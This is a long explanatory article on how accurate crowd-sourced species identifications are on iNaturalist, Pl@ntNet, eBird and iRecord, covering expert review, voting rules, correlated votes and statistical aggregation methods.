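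Validators who defer to earlier names can only push the accuracy estimate up, although iNaturalist saw no reason why validators' mistakes should raise it rather than lower it. Accepting a wrong name counts an error as correct, while accepting a right name doesn't distort the estimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 names are wrong and validators accept 30 of the wrong ones. Only 20 errors are then found, so the estimated error rate is 2% when the true rate is 5%.

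One participant described a case that looks like deference. A honey bee from Livingstone, Zambia, had been identified as the subspecies *Apis mellifera scutellata*. The participant knew from a doctoral thesis that two subspecies interbreed in that area, so bees from there can't be assigned to either. The participant therefore identified it only as a honey bee, but the next three people all agreed with the subspecies. Loarie thought such cases probably came more from different attitudes to risk than from people following one another, but said he would like to hear the validators' reasons.

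Another participant defended open review on the grounds that a taxonomist who re-examines a museum specimen can read the labels left by earlier experts, and nobody expects otherwise. This is a good argument for using open review to get the name right, because an earlier identification may draw attention to a feature the reviewer would have missed, but a weaker one for using it to find out how often the earlier names were wrong.

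### Who counted as qualified

A separate problem is that people could qualify as validators with only three past identifications that the community had accepted. Loarie admitted that someone who called 1,000 unidentified insects "honey bee" might qualify by being right three times by luck. Identifications of a person's own photos also counted. One participant in the third round was asked to check a beetle of the genus *Diplotaxis*, but had identified that genus only in three of their own observations. Each time, they had accepted a suggestion from iNaturalist's image-recognition model that they could not verify.

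The matching also depended on the name being tested. If a record is wrongly labeled species A, iNaturalist looks for people who have identified species A before. A participant in the third round pointed out that these may be the people who name that species too readily, while those who think such photos should be identified only to genus never make the three identifications needed to qualify. For a very rare species, even the world's leading specialist might not have made three.

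iNaturalist's defence was practical. It acknowledged that some users would prefer validators with credentials from outside the platform, and asked how anyone could vet and organise such people in sufficient numbers. The third round alone had more than 2,750 validators. They also had a safe way out when a record was beyond them, since answering "beetles" makes it uncertain, not correct. This safeguard works if people admit what they don't know, and the many participants who complained about being sent unfamiliar organisms suggest that a good number of them did.

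### Experts who could not see it

iNaturalist had tried blind review seven years earlier. In March 2017, Loarie (2017), in *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, reported that two prolific identifiers had both named 3,598 of the same observations and contradicted each other on only two. One of them, Jakob, replied that the true number was more than ten. He had since corrected his own mistakes, and with them the disagreements had disappeared from the site. Agreement measured afterwards can thus look better than it was. Jakob suggested having independent specialists identify a random, worldwide sample.

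Loarie's team set out to recruit taxonomists from museums, universities and wildlife agencies and gave them a version of the identification page that hid the community's names. The team also stored each record's name from just before the expert answered, so that later corrections couldn't erase a disagreement. iNaturalist's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* reports that 88% of the first 1,156 expert identifications matched or refined the existing name, and 8% put the organism on a different branch of the taxonomy. In the remaining 4%, the expert gave only a broader group, which the team took as a sign that the existing name was too precise. The proportions were the same at 2,552 identifications.

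The 88% from the blind exercise of 2017 and the 95% from 2024 cover different records, so they are not directly comparable. The experts in 2017 could not see whether a record was already Research Grade, so their figure is more comparable to the 87% correct in the whole first sample of 2024. The shares counted as incorrect differ more, at 12% in 2017 and 5% in the first round of 2024, when a further 8% were uncertain. The 2017 exercise had no "uncertain" category, so an expert who wrote "genus" only out of caution was counted as disagreeing. This inflates the 4% of records where the expert gave a broader identification, but not the 8% where the expert put the organism on a different branch of the taxonomy.

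Some of that 8% came from the experts' own errors. The blind page could leave out the observer's description, so when a photo showed two plants, the expert sometimes named the wrong one. One participant, who usually made no mistakes in 50 plant identifications, made two or three when working blind and blamed the missing context. Another admitted choosing the wrong organism from the menu and using a tablet that cut off the right side of wide photos. They suggested testing every expert on records with known answers, whatever their credentials. Experts could also skip records, so the ones they identified were not a random sample.

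The blind exercise therefore probably overstates the crowd's errors, and the open experiments probably understate them. In 2024 a participant proposed measuring the effect directly by giving the same difficult records to two groups and showing the earlier names to only one. A spider specialist in the 2017 exercise had already suggested hiding only other people's identifications and keeping the context. iNaturalist used neither idea in the five rounds up to December 2025. Loarie had been candid about the label itself in 2017, and in a later post under the same title, iNaturalist called its threshold for Research Grade "currently pretty naive".

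### How professional collections compare

Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not settle whether the labels were good enough, and defenders of iNaturalist often compare them with museum records. Loarie cited a study of plants from the southeastern United States in which 84% of iNaturalist's Research Grade records were correct, against 76% of records from herbaria (collections of dried plants). Another participant cited studies that found misidentifications in about 20% of specimens in the two main collections of Texas land snails and in 47% of European ivy specimens. Others doubted that these cases were typical, and one who knew insect collections estimated that bees and wasps in museums were more accurately identified than Research Grade records as a whole.

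The plant study only partly supports the accuracy of crowd identifications. iNaturalist was more accurate than herbaria, but its 84% accuracy in the study was 11 points below the platform's own average, even though the region studied has many observers. Either a different mix of species or stricter reviewers could explain this gap.

iNaturalist had about 108 million Research Grade observations in early 2024, so even a small error rate means many wrong names. Loarie accepted that the first result implied about 2 million incorrect names and another 3 million uncertain ones. One critic pointed out that if 5% of records were wrong, a range map based on 1,000 records would have about 50 false points, any of which could lie far outside the species' true range.

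### Three ways for a label to fail

An error rate combines mistakes that have different causes. The first round had only 13 incorrect Research Grade records, but iNaturalist described each one. Together with the 14 uncertain records, they show three distinct kinds of failure.

The most familiar kind of error is a *wrong answer*, where the photo shows one species and the label names another. Validators put 8 of the 13 records on a different branch of the taxonomic tree. Such errors can accumulate where a well-known species has a little-known lookalike. A participant gave the example of *Amanita bisporigera*, a white mushroom with 1,748 Research Grade records in North America, and its lookalike *Amanita suballiacea*, which had 59. Among DNA-sequenced specimens, the counts were 51 and 28. If the Research Grade records had the same mix, about 640 of the combined 1,807 would be *suballiacea*,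 and about a third of the *bisporigera* labels would be wrong. The real share may be lower, since people may be more likely to sequence a mushroom that looks unusual. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many identifiers, and the image-recognition model that assists them, favor the better-known name.

An *over-precise answer* names a species when the photo supports only a genus or a larger group. The species may be right, but the evidence doesn't rule out the others. Validators found over-precise answers in 3 of the 13 incorrect records. Recognizing one requires knowing the possible lookalikes, which vary from place to place. Loarie, who identifies crabs, is confident naming the smooth-handed ghost crab in eastern Australia, where it has two possible lookalikes. In Southeast Asia it has about six, so he would stop at the genus there.

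It also depends on how much doubt is acceptable when naming a species, and iNaturalist's advice on this changed. Before the first round, it told validators to choose the finest name they thought was 99.99% certain. When it reported the results, it gave a rule of thumb of about 99%, which allows a hundred times the chance of error. In three of the four uncertain records where validators had contradicted each other, one accepted the species and the other thought the photo didn't justify it. They may have agreed about what the photo showed and differed only on how certain they had to be to name the species.

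Labels can also be less precise than the photo allows. At an event in Western Australia, experts refined more than 2,400 coarse names to species, according to Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia*. The accuracy experiments count coarse names like these as correct, and the missing detail affects only the precision figure.

The third failure is *photos that cannot identify a single species*. Two of the 13 incorrect records combined photos of different organisms, so no single species name could be right for the whole record. iNaturalist estimated that it had about 350,000 observations like this, and in February 2024 it added the vote that removes them from Research Grade. Other records show one organism, but with too little detail to identify its species. These include the 7 uncertain records in which validators could neither confirm nor reject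 the species, at least as far as those validators could tell.

Loarie described a case of this kind when planning the 2017 exercise. An observer clearly sees a monarch butterfly fly past but gets only a blurred photo, which could equally show a viceroy, a similar species. The observer correctly labels it a monarch, but neither an expert nor an AI system can confirm that from the photo alone. More votes based on the same photo won't help, because only the observer saw the butterfly clearly.

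## Can an expert overrule the crowd, and does it help?

On iNaturalist, a specialist who finds a wrong name on a Research Grade record can often demote the record alone, but needs several other people to help put the right name in its place. On Pl@ntNet, a single botanist with a long track record can outvote newcomers. eBird and the British site iRecord appoint people to decide. Expert attention improves labels, but when 50 experts worked through records from Western Australia, they confirmed and refined identifications far more often than they overruled them.

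### One vote to block, five to correct

Suppose two volunteers have identified a weevil as species A, and a specialist sees that it is species B, in the same genus. The specialist gets one vote, like anyone else. Species A now has exactly two thirds of the votes, which is not enough, so the record loses Research Grade and its label goes back to the genus.

Making species B the label takes much more. If the two volunteers never return, B needs five votes, because four out of six is again exactly two thirds, which is not enough. The specialist has to find four more people who can recognise the weevil or will accept the specialist's identification.

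| Wrong votes that stay | Votes for the right species that end Research Grade | Votes that make the right species Research Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

These numbers fit what users describe. In the forum thread *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?*, one identifier recalled records where four or five people had agreed on a wrong name and gone inactive. To reverse each one, the identifier tagged eight to ten others, which would make nine to eleven votes including the identifier's own.

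If both volunteers come back and switch to species B, the specialist needs nobody else to correct the record, but one volunteer is not enough. In another thread, *Why not empower recognised experts?*, a user described this happening several times. The user had posted a wrong name, a stranger had agreed with it, and the user later accepted an expert's correction. The stranger had left by then, so the record stayed unresolved. The right name had two of the three votes, the same share that had been too small to confirm the wrong name.

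A user in *Blog Post Discussion* said that an iNaturalist project for records caught in disagreements like these holds over half a million, some of them junk. They are a tiny part of the site's 300 million observations, but clearing them requires votes from the people with the least time to spare.

A specialist who knows only that species A is wrong can vote for the genus and mark the vote as a disagreement. This blocks A just as well, but the disagreement also counts against species B. B would then need seven votes instead of five, unless the specialist came back to change the vote.

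Because all votes count equally, a newcomer can block Research Grade as easily as an expert can. If two people identify a species correctly and a third mistakenly disagrees, the observation loses Research Grade until one more person votes for the correct name. It is therefore easy to question a name, but hard to overturn one when several of its supporters don't return to change their votes.

### Outvoting a botanist on Pl@ntNet

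On Pl@ntNet, a user with 100 correctly identified species has a weight of 8.23, against a newcomer's 0.74, and can alone overrule two newcomers. If the experienced user is wrong and four newcomers agree on the right name, the experienced user still holds 73% of the weight and the wrong label stays valid. A fifth newcomer lowers that share to 69%, below the 70% that Pl@ntNet requires, so the observation drops out of the training data but keeps its wrong name. Twelve newcomers can change the name, but with only 52% of the weight they can't make the corrected label valid. That would take 26 newcomers.

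Observations get so few votes that 26 newcomers will not vote on one. In practice the correction has to come from another experienced user, and even that may not be enough. A botanist who has named 400 species has a weight of 17.4, which would change the name but is only 68% of the total, so the label would not become valid until three newcomers agreed with the botanist. Here too, blocking a label is easier than correcting it, but the user who has named more species has the advantage.

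### Appointed reviewers

eBird gives the decision to particular people and asks them mostly about unusual records. Volunteers with expert local knowledge write a filter for each region, listing the highest count of each species to expect at each time of year. In eBird's example from Lubbock County, Texas, the filter flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, any common raven whatever the season, and any barn swallow in midwinter. A flagged record stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer has looked at the observer's notes, photos or recordings. The reviewer then accepts it or marks it "Unconfirmed".

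This override lets expert reviewers decide whether the public sees a record, but not change the bird's identification. Observers keep the record on their own lists either way.

The filters make the reviewers' work manageable. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reported that more than 1,300 reviewers had examined almost 23 million observations since 2002. The database then held about half a billion, so fewer than 5% had needed a reviewer. The reviews took more than 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds a record. Reviewers validated 57% of the records they evaluated. The other 43% were not all misidentifications, because a record can also stay unconfirmed when the evidence is insufficient, and reviewers ask for more evidence for rarer birds.

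A filter can miss an error when someone mistakes one common bird for another, because the wrong name is also one it expects. Some filter editors therefore flag regularly occurring species that are hard to identify. Anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can also report a misidentified photo or recording. Without a photo or recording, other people have little evidence to check the identification against.

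Reviewers are also unevenly spread, and some regions have only one or two. Kelling explains that where a region had no active participants, such as Kamchatka in Russia, staff searched birdwatchers' mailing lists for suitable reviewers, which was the method least likely to work. Partner organisations that recruited their own reviewers did best.

On iRecord, appointed experts review ordinary records as well as unusual ones. Most are volunteers for Britain's national recording schemes, each of which collects records of one group of organisms. According to Butterfly Conservation, which covers butterflies and moths, the relevant scheme must agree before anyone is given a verifier's rights. iRecord can rely on the schemes to certify experts because they already existed and knew the people involved.

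These verifiers also record why they accepted a name. iRecord's *Verification and record checks* distinguishes two kinds of accepted record. "Correct" means the verifier has confirmed the species, usually from a photo or specimen. "Considered correct" means the verifier has seen neither and has judged the record by how hard the species is to identify, whether the date and place fit, and how skilled the recorder is. A few schemes also let automatic rules mark uncontroversial records as "considered correct", according to the Biological Records Centre's *Feedback from verification workshop led by Martin Harvey and Andy Musgrove* (2019). An accepted record is therefore not always an expert's identification, but users can tell from the detailed status which records a verifier confirmed.

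British iNaturalist records can go through both systems. The Biological Records Centre's *Apps and technology* describes how they are passed to iRecord, where verifiers can check names that the crowd has already voted on. *Best Practice for Using iNaturalist in the UK* (2026) advises observers to display their real names if they want their records to fit into this system. That makes sense if a verifier's decision may depend on who saw the animal.

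Records can wait a long time for an expert to check them. *Supporting verification using new technologies*, by Lowe, Pocock and Bowler, reports that 85% of unverified records in August 2025 were less than a year old. For fungi and lichens, however, verifiers reached a large proportion of records only after ten years, when the schemes had recruited new people. In focus groups, verifiers called their workload manageable but growing, and some schemes relied on a few individuals. Most of the verifiers gave priority to records with photographs, records from experienced people, or distinctive and common species. This clears the queue efficiently, but experts spend much of their time on identifications that were probably right already.

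### Pl@ntNet's test of four rules

Lefort and colleagues applied four voting rules to the same Pl@ntNet votes to find out which comes closest to expert answers. They scored the results against their 98 botanists' answers on 26,811 observations.

| Rule | How it chooses a label | Match with the botanists |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Every vote counts equally, with ties broken at random | 97% |
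| Agreement weighting | Users count for more if they usually agree with the majority | 98% |
| Two-thirds rule | Needs at least two votes and two thirds agreement | 60% |
| Pl@ntNet's rule | Users count for more if they have identified more species | 99% |

The two-thirds rule scored only 60%, mostly because the team counted withheld labels as wrong. Only 17,125 of the observations had at least two votes, so the rule could not label the other 9,686, and its highest possible score was 64%.

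Withholding that many labels is a real drawback for someone collecting training data, as the team was. But it doesn't mean that 40% of the rule's labels were wrong. On observations where voters disagreed, the labels it did give were more precise than those from majority vote or agreement weighting, though less precise than Pl@ntNet's. The 60% figure also isn't a score for iNaturalist, because the team tested a simplified version of its rule.

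The other three figures have a more serious problem. An observation entered the test because a botanist had voted on it, so if it had only one vote, that vote was the botanist's. The team's 2024 preprint does not say that they removed the botanists' votes before applying the rules, and the scores suggest that they left them in. Without those votes, 36% of the observations would have had no votes to count, and majority vote could not have reached 97%. For more than a third of the test, then, the team was apparently comparing the botanist's answer with itself.

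If the botanists' votes counted, a majority vote could be wrong only where someone had disagreed with the botanist, which happened in 1,263 observations. Majority vote was wrong in 3% of the whole test, or about 800 observations, so it would have sided with the botanist in only about a third of the disputes. Pl@ntNet's rule, with about 270 mismatches, would have sided with the botanist in nearly four fifths. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but the gap on disputed observations is much wider than the overall gap between 97% and 99%.

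The test gives good evidence that Pl@ntNet's rule lets botanists overrule the crowd. The algorithm had no information about who the botanists were, but counting species still gave most of them enough weight. The rule also kept almost 90% of the species they had identified in the disputed observations, compared with 71% for majority vote. But a rule that always copied the botanist would have scored 100%, so the 99% can't be used to estimate accuracy on the millions of observations where no botanist voted.

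iNaturalist had already found a way around this. Russo (2018), in *research grade*, asked for a third vote before a record could qualify, and Loarie replied that the site was exploring an "earned reputation" model that would estimate identifiers' skill and each record's risk of error together. To test it, the team took experts' identifications from the past year as the truth and then used a copy of the database from a year earlier, before those experts had voted. The expert's answer could then check the crowd's label without having helped to produce it. The method still depends on experts being right, and on which records they chose to identify.

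### Fifty experts in Western Australia

A 2025 study by Mesaglio and colleagues gives a better idea of what experts add when they join a crowd. They recruited 50 experts to work on iNaturalist's plant records from three national parks in Western Australia, spending one week each on Kalbarri, Lesueur and Fitzgerald River.

According to Botany One's account of the study, 92% of the roughly 7,000 records with a species name were already correctly identified. The figure was 97% for Research Grade records and nearly 90% for records still awaiting confirmation. That left about 560 wrong species names for the experts to overrule.

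The experts made many more changes of other kinds. More than 5,000 records newly reached Research Grade, an increase of 250%, which implies roughly 2,000 before the event and 7,000 after. The experts also refined many coarse names to species. Most of these records had lacked a second person who knew the plant. The event also added 183 newly recorded species across the three parks.

In 83% of the volunteers' errors, the right species was in the same genus as the one they named. A single dissenting expert would therefore often have left the record with a correct genus, even without enough votes to change it to the right species. Some errors had little to do with carelessness. In *Geleznowia*, 28.9% of names were wrong, but the genus had only one recognised species until 2020. Since a revision in 2023 it has had seven in Western Australia, and a specialist is more likely than a volunteer to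 have kept up with the changes.

Experts were scarce for some of the plants that most needed them. In the forum discussion *The value of expert identification blitzes*, one of the study's researchers quoted its warning that a large proportion of *Acacia*, *Dampiera* and *Synaphea* records went unreviewed, because these species are often difficult to identify from photographs and iNaturalist had few or no active specialists in them. The accuracy figures probably don't hold for those genera. The researchers recommended recruiting specialists, particularly for neglected groups. These specialists could also tell observers which features to photograph next time.

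### Should experts have formal status?

iNaturalist's users have argued for years about whether experts should get more than one vote. The user who opened *Why not empower recognised experts?* wanted one expert's identification to be enough for Research Grade, while newcomers would need three. It made no sense, in this user's view, for the world authority on an insect family to have to debate each name with anyone who had downloaded the app. Such arguments put experts off, and the image-recognition model learns from the mistakes that remain.

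The first objection was practical: somebody would have to decide who is an expert, and iNaturalist's staff have no time to vet people. Requiring a museum post or publications would exclude amateurs the site depends on. iRecord can leave the choice to its recording schemes, but iNaturalist covers every organism in every country, and no such body exists for many of them.

Experts also make mistakes. One user complained that government fish specialists in Ontario were terrible at identifying fish from photos. Better evidence comes from the Western Australian event, where a few experts corrected their own earlier identifications of herbarium specimens. Loarie thought in 2017 that even the site's experts had error rates of at least 1%.

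Even a 1% error rate would justify giving an expert some extra power. Suppose the crowd is wrong on 30 of 1,000 records, an expert who checks them all is wrong on 10, and their mistakes fall on different records. The expert will disagree with the crowd on 40 records and be right on 30 of them. If the expert's identification automatically replaces the crowd's, the number of wrong labels falls from 30 to 10. If the expert can only block the crowd's label, no wrong labels remain, but the platform loses 10 correct ones, and the other 30 blocked records still need a correct identification. If the expert is no more accurate than the crowd, replacing labels doesn't reduce the number of errors, but blocking still removes them. This all assumes that the expert has time to check 1,000 records.

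Prolific identifiers are tired of what one of them, in *Blog Post Discussion*, called "thanks" confirmations, where the observer agrees with a name only because someone supplied it. The record then reaches Research Grade on one considered opinion, and the identifier is solely responsible for it. The identifier who used that term proposed a further grade that would require two people other than the observer to agree, unless the observer had enough experience with the group. Other identifiers delete their own vote when someone copies it without looking, or put the name in a comment, where nobody can click "agree".

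However, a higher standard would reduce the number of people whose votes count, so users would wait longer for identifications. One newcomer had already waited more than three weeks without a single identification for five bumblebee photos. Others feared that newcomers would stop taking part if experts could overrule them. They pointed to Citizendium, an online encyclopedia that relied on certified experts and died out, while Wikipedia attracted experts without giving them formal rank. The comparison is suggestive, but the two projects also differed in other ways.

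Many experienced identifiers, like newcomers, also come to learn. In iNaturalist's December 2025 survey of nearly 2,500 people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications, the most common reason for identifying was to learn and become a better naturalist, according to the WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action*. These people would have to supply most of the extra votes under a stricter rule, and many of them would probably not qualify as experts by a formal standard.

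Defenders of equal votes also argue that expert control can make errors harder to fix. Users in *Does 'Research Grade' actually mean anything?* described spending hours trying to reach the managers of expert-run databases about misidentified plants, often without a reply. One user who had examined an expert-verified platform put its error rate above 10%, rising to 40% for one difficult species. These accounts are anecdotal, and the users did not name the databases. On iNaturalist, anyone can challenge a record immediately, even if correcting it takes five votes.

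Some proposals would help experts without letting them decide a name alone. One was to put a visible mark beside the names of people who work on a taxonomic group, without giving their votes extra weight. Supporters thought it would help others recognise experts who use the site too rarely to appear on the leaderboards. A sceptic replied that people already agree too quickly with anyone whose profile looks authoritative, and had toned down their own profile for that reason. An orchid identifier was tired of posting explained corrections to records with three wrong votes and seeing nothing change. They suggested that one expert's vote might be enough to move such a record back to the genus, which currently takes two people. They also called this idea a slippery slope and wanted no other changes to the voting system.

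## When do more votes stop helping?

How much extra votes help depends on whether volunteers identify the species independently. If three volunteers each study a photo of an orchid and reach the same name alone, their agreement is strong evidence. If the second and third just click "agree", the label is no more reliable than the first volunteer's guess. Either way, if the name is wrong, they outnumber a lone specialist who corrects it by three votes to one.

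### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its assumptions. Each voter chooses between two answers. All voters are equally competent, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. They also vote independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, and with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

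If three voters are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five voters, this rises to 94.2%.

By the same theorem, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. Accuracy on some identifications is close to 50%. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016), experts and non-experts both scored below 60% when judging whether pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides showed the same species. If three independent voters were each right 60% of the time, their majority would be right only 64.8% of the time.

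For a vote that has already happened, the lead matters more than the total. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d)

where p is each voter's chance of being right, q is the chance of being wrong, and d is the number of votes by which the majority leads. With voters who are right 80% of the time, a lead of two gives 94.1%, whether the vote was 2–0 or 10–8.

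iNaturalist's rule looks at proportions instead. A 2–0 vote qualifies for Research Grade, while an 8–4 vote doesn't, because eight out of twelve is exactly two thirds. By the formula, the 8–4 vote is the stronger evidence, at 99.6%. But the formula assumes that every photo is equally hard, and one that splits twelve people eight to four is probably harder than most. iNaturalist's caution is reasonable if the split is a sign that people are less reliable on that photo.

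### When the second voter copies the first

Species identification usually offers more than two possible answers, which can help because people who get a photo wrong may split their votes among several names. The worst case is a species with a single look-alike, where everyone who gets it wrong picks the same name.

Suppose two volunteers each misidentify 20% of photos, always as the same look-alike. If they judge independently, both are right on 64% of photos and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68%, and 5.9% of the agreed labels (4 out of 68) are wrong. If their errors were split evenly among four look-alikes, 1.5% of the agreed labels would be wrong.

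If the second volunteer copies the first volunteer on half the photos and judges the rest independently, both are right on 72% of photos and both are wrong on 12%, so 14.3% of the agreed labels are wrong.

| How often the second volunteer copies | Agreed labels per 1,000 photos | Wrong labels among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |
| A quarter of the time | 760 | 80 | 10.5% |
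| Half the time | 840 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Always | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Copying makes a platform look more productive because more records reach agreement, but the vote count doesn't show that the labels have become less reliable. When the second volunteer copies half the time, 500 of the 840 agreed labels reflect only one person's judgement.

Copying a better identifier does less damage, but the second vote still adds less than it seems to. If the first volunteer is right 95% of the time and the second votes independently, 1.3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the second copies the first volunteer half the time, 3.4% are wrong.

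### How many votes are ten votes worth?

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation, r. It is 0 when two voters make mistakes independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. In the example above, copying half the time gives r = 0.5.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would be about as informative as the ones actually cast:

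effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula is based on how much the share of correct votes varies from one group of voters to another. If voters are independent, the variance of that share is inversely proportional to n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel out. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would have the same variance.

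Ten votes with a correlation of r = 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent votes (10 / 3.7). Five such votes are worth 2.3, so the last five add less than half a vote. The total never exceeds 1/r, here 3.3, however many people vote. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1 is worth about ten independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the same ceiling applies to panels of AI models that judge other models' answers.

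*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a normal approximation to estimate a majority's accuracy from its effective number of votes. If ten voters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the majority is right about 89% of the time, roughly the same as with three independent voters. Ten independent voters would reach about 99%.

The correlation between votes can be lower than the rate of copying. Suppose several people each follow the same prolific identifier with probability π and otherwise judge for themselves. Karge shows that the correlation between any two followers is π², provided that the identifier is as accurate as they are. Two followers' votes are linked only when both copy, so following half the time gives r = 0.25.

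In iNaturalist's first accuracy experiment, each record had four validators, who could read one another's answers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a value used here only for illustration, the four validators would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

### Everyone is looking at the same photo

Hiding earlier votes would stop people from copying one another, but it would not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that secret votes are independent. People who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can mislead them all. Two beginners who use the same field guide will tend to miss any species it omits. An AI system that suggests the same name to both can also lead them to the same mistake.

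Photos are the most obvious shared evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, distinguish jurors who each find their own clue from jurors who all hear the same case in court. In their example, you know that a defendant is guilty and then learn that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The evidence must have been misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote the same way. If the votes had been independent, you could not have used the first ten to predict the eleventh.

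When all voters have the same evidence, adding voters provably moves the majority towards the best possible reading of that evidence. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. If a blurred photo could equally show a monarch or a viceroy butterfly, a second photo from another angle could help more than a thousand extra votes.

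Extra votes help less when some photos mislead most volunteers. Suppose volunteers are right 95% of the time on four photos out of five. On the fifth they are right only 20% of the time, because it shows a little-known species that resembles a common one. A single volunteer is still right on 80% of the photos, as in the first example, but a majority of three is right on only 81.5%, compared with 89.6% in that example. As more people vote, the majority gets nearly all the easy photos right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy falls back towards 80%.

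More votes stop helping on photos that mislead most people. Correlation between votes is not enough to cause this. According to *Odds Law*, a majority still converges on the truth if shared influences make voters less reliable without pushing them below an even chance of being right. Extra votes then still help, but less than they seem to.

Groups of people also differ in which mistakes they share. In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) grouped people by the errors they tended to make when labelling small pictures of everyday objects. One group might often mistake horses for deer and trucks for cars. Two people from the same group would confirm each other's errors more often than two people from different groups, even if their overall accuracy was the same.

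### Estimating who is reliable

If some voters are better than others, it makes sense to give them more weight. The standard way to do this when nobody knows the right answers comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate error rates for clinicians. Their method estimates the voters' error rates and the true labels together:

1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
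2. Treat those labels as true and work out how often each voter gives each answer for each true species. Someone might call species B by its right name 70% of the time and call it species A 30% of the time. Also estimate how common each species is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every photo.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

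Weighting votes by accuracy can let one accurate voter outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose species A and B are equally common, two voters who are right 60% of the time say A, and one who is right 95% of the time says B. If the answer is A, the chance of getting these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it is B, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. B is therefore the better label, with an 89% probability of being correct.

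Dawid–Skene and related methods, which estimate each worker's reliability, often work well. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares them with majority voting on labels from paid online workers. In one dataset, workers had to tell apart two similar blue birds. The majority was wrong on about 21% of the pictures, and the methods that estimate reliability made far fewer mistakes.

But the third step multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent once the true species is known. If four people each make a particular mistake 10% of the time, the method calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four make it. If they all learned the mistake from the same guide, the actual chance could be 1 in 10.

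A shared mistake can also corrupt the estimates of who is reliable. Suppose 50 photos show species A and 50 show species B. Four volunteers know only species A and use that name for every photo, while a specialist gets all 100 right. The majority vote labels every photo A, so the four volunteers look perfect and the specialist seems to be wrong half the time. When the method relabels the photos using these error rates, it again labels every photo A, so it stops. It cannot distinguish a specialist who recognizes a second species from a careless voter who reports one that isn't there.

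*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that statistical methods of this kind mistake real disagreement for error. The objection mostly concerns questions that may have several legitimate answers, such as whether a comment is hateful. In the species example, only one answer is right, and the method still discards it.

With 11,425 species and an average of 11 votes per user, Pl@ntNet has far too little data for the full method. Weighting users by how often they agree with the majority is much simpler, but it also depends on the majority. Among the disputed observations in Lefort and colleagues' test, weighting by agreement kept 73% of the species that the botanists had identified, only slightly more than the 71% kept by a plain majority vote.

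### The surprisingly popular answer

If most people share a mistake, the few who know better may also know that most people make it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their method then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes.

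The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but most of them also expect the majority to say yes. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

The same reasoning could apply to two similar mushrooms, one well known and one obscure. Suppose that 95% of voters choose the well-known name when the photo shows the well-known species, and 70% still choose it when the photo shows the obscure one. Voters know both figures but are unsure which species the photo shows. Each will predict that the well-known name gets between 70% and 95% of the vote, depending on how confident they are that it is correct. If the photo shows the obscure species, about 70% will choose the well-known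 name, less than the average prediction. The obscure name will get about 30%, more than predicted, so the method chooses it.

This method works for any two answers if each answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, and if voters know roughly how many votes to expect in each case. It also needs enough voters to measure both shares. With more than two possible answers, the conditions are stricter. The method can't help if nobody recognises the obscure species, because then the votes contain no evidence of it.

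Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, artwork prices, and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions. Across these tests, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick and colleagues (2020) applied it to forecasts of football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections, with more modest results. It did slightly better than other methods when the researchers used only forecasts from people who had scored well on a test of relevant knowledge.

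The method would be hard to use on iNaturalist or Pl@ntNet. Neither platform collects predictions, and most observations have too few votes to compare with predictions. Voters who can already see the other votes also have nothing to predict. The method might suit a small set of difficult photos shown to a few dozen people who cannot see one another's answers, but some of them would still need to know the less familiar species and understand how others go wrong.

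### Do people copy what they see?

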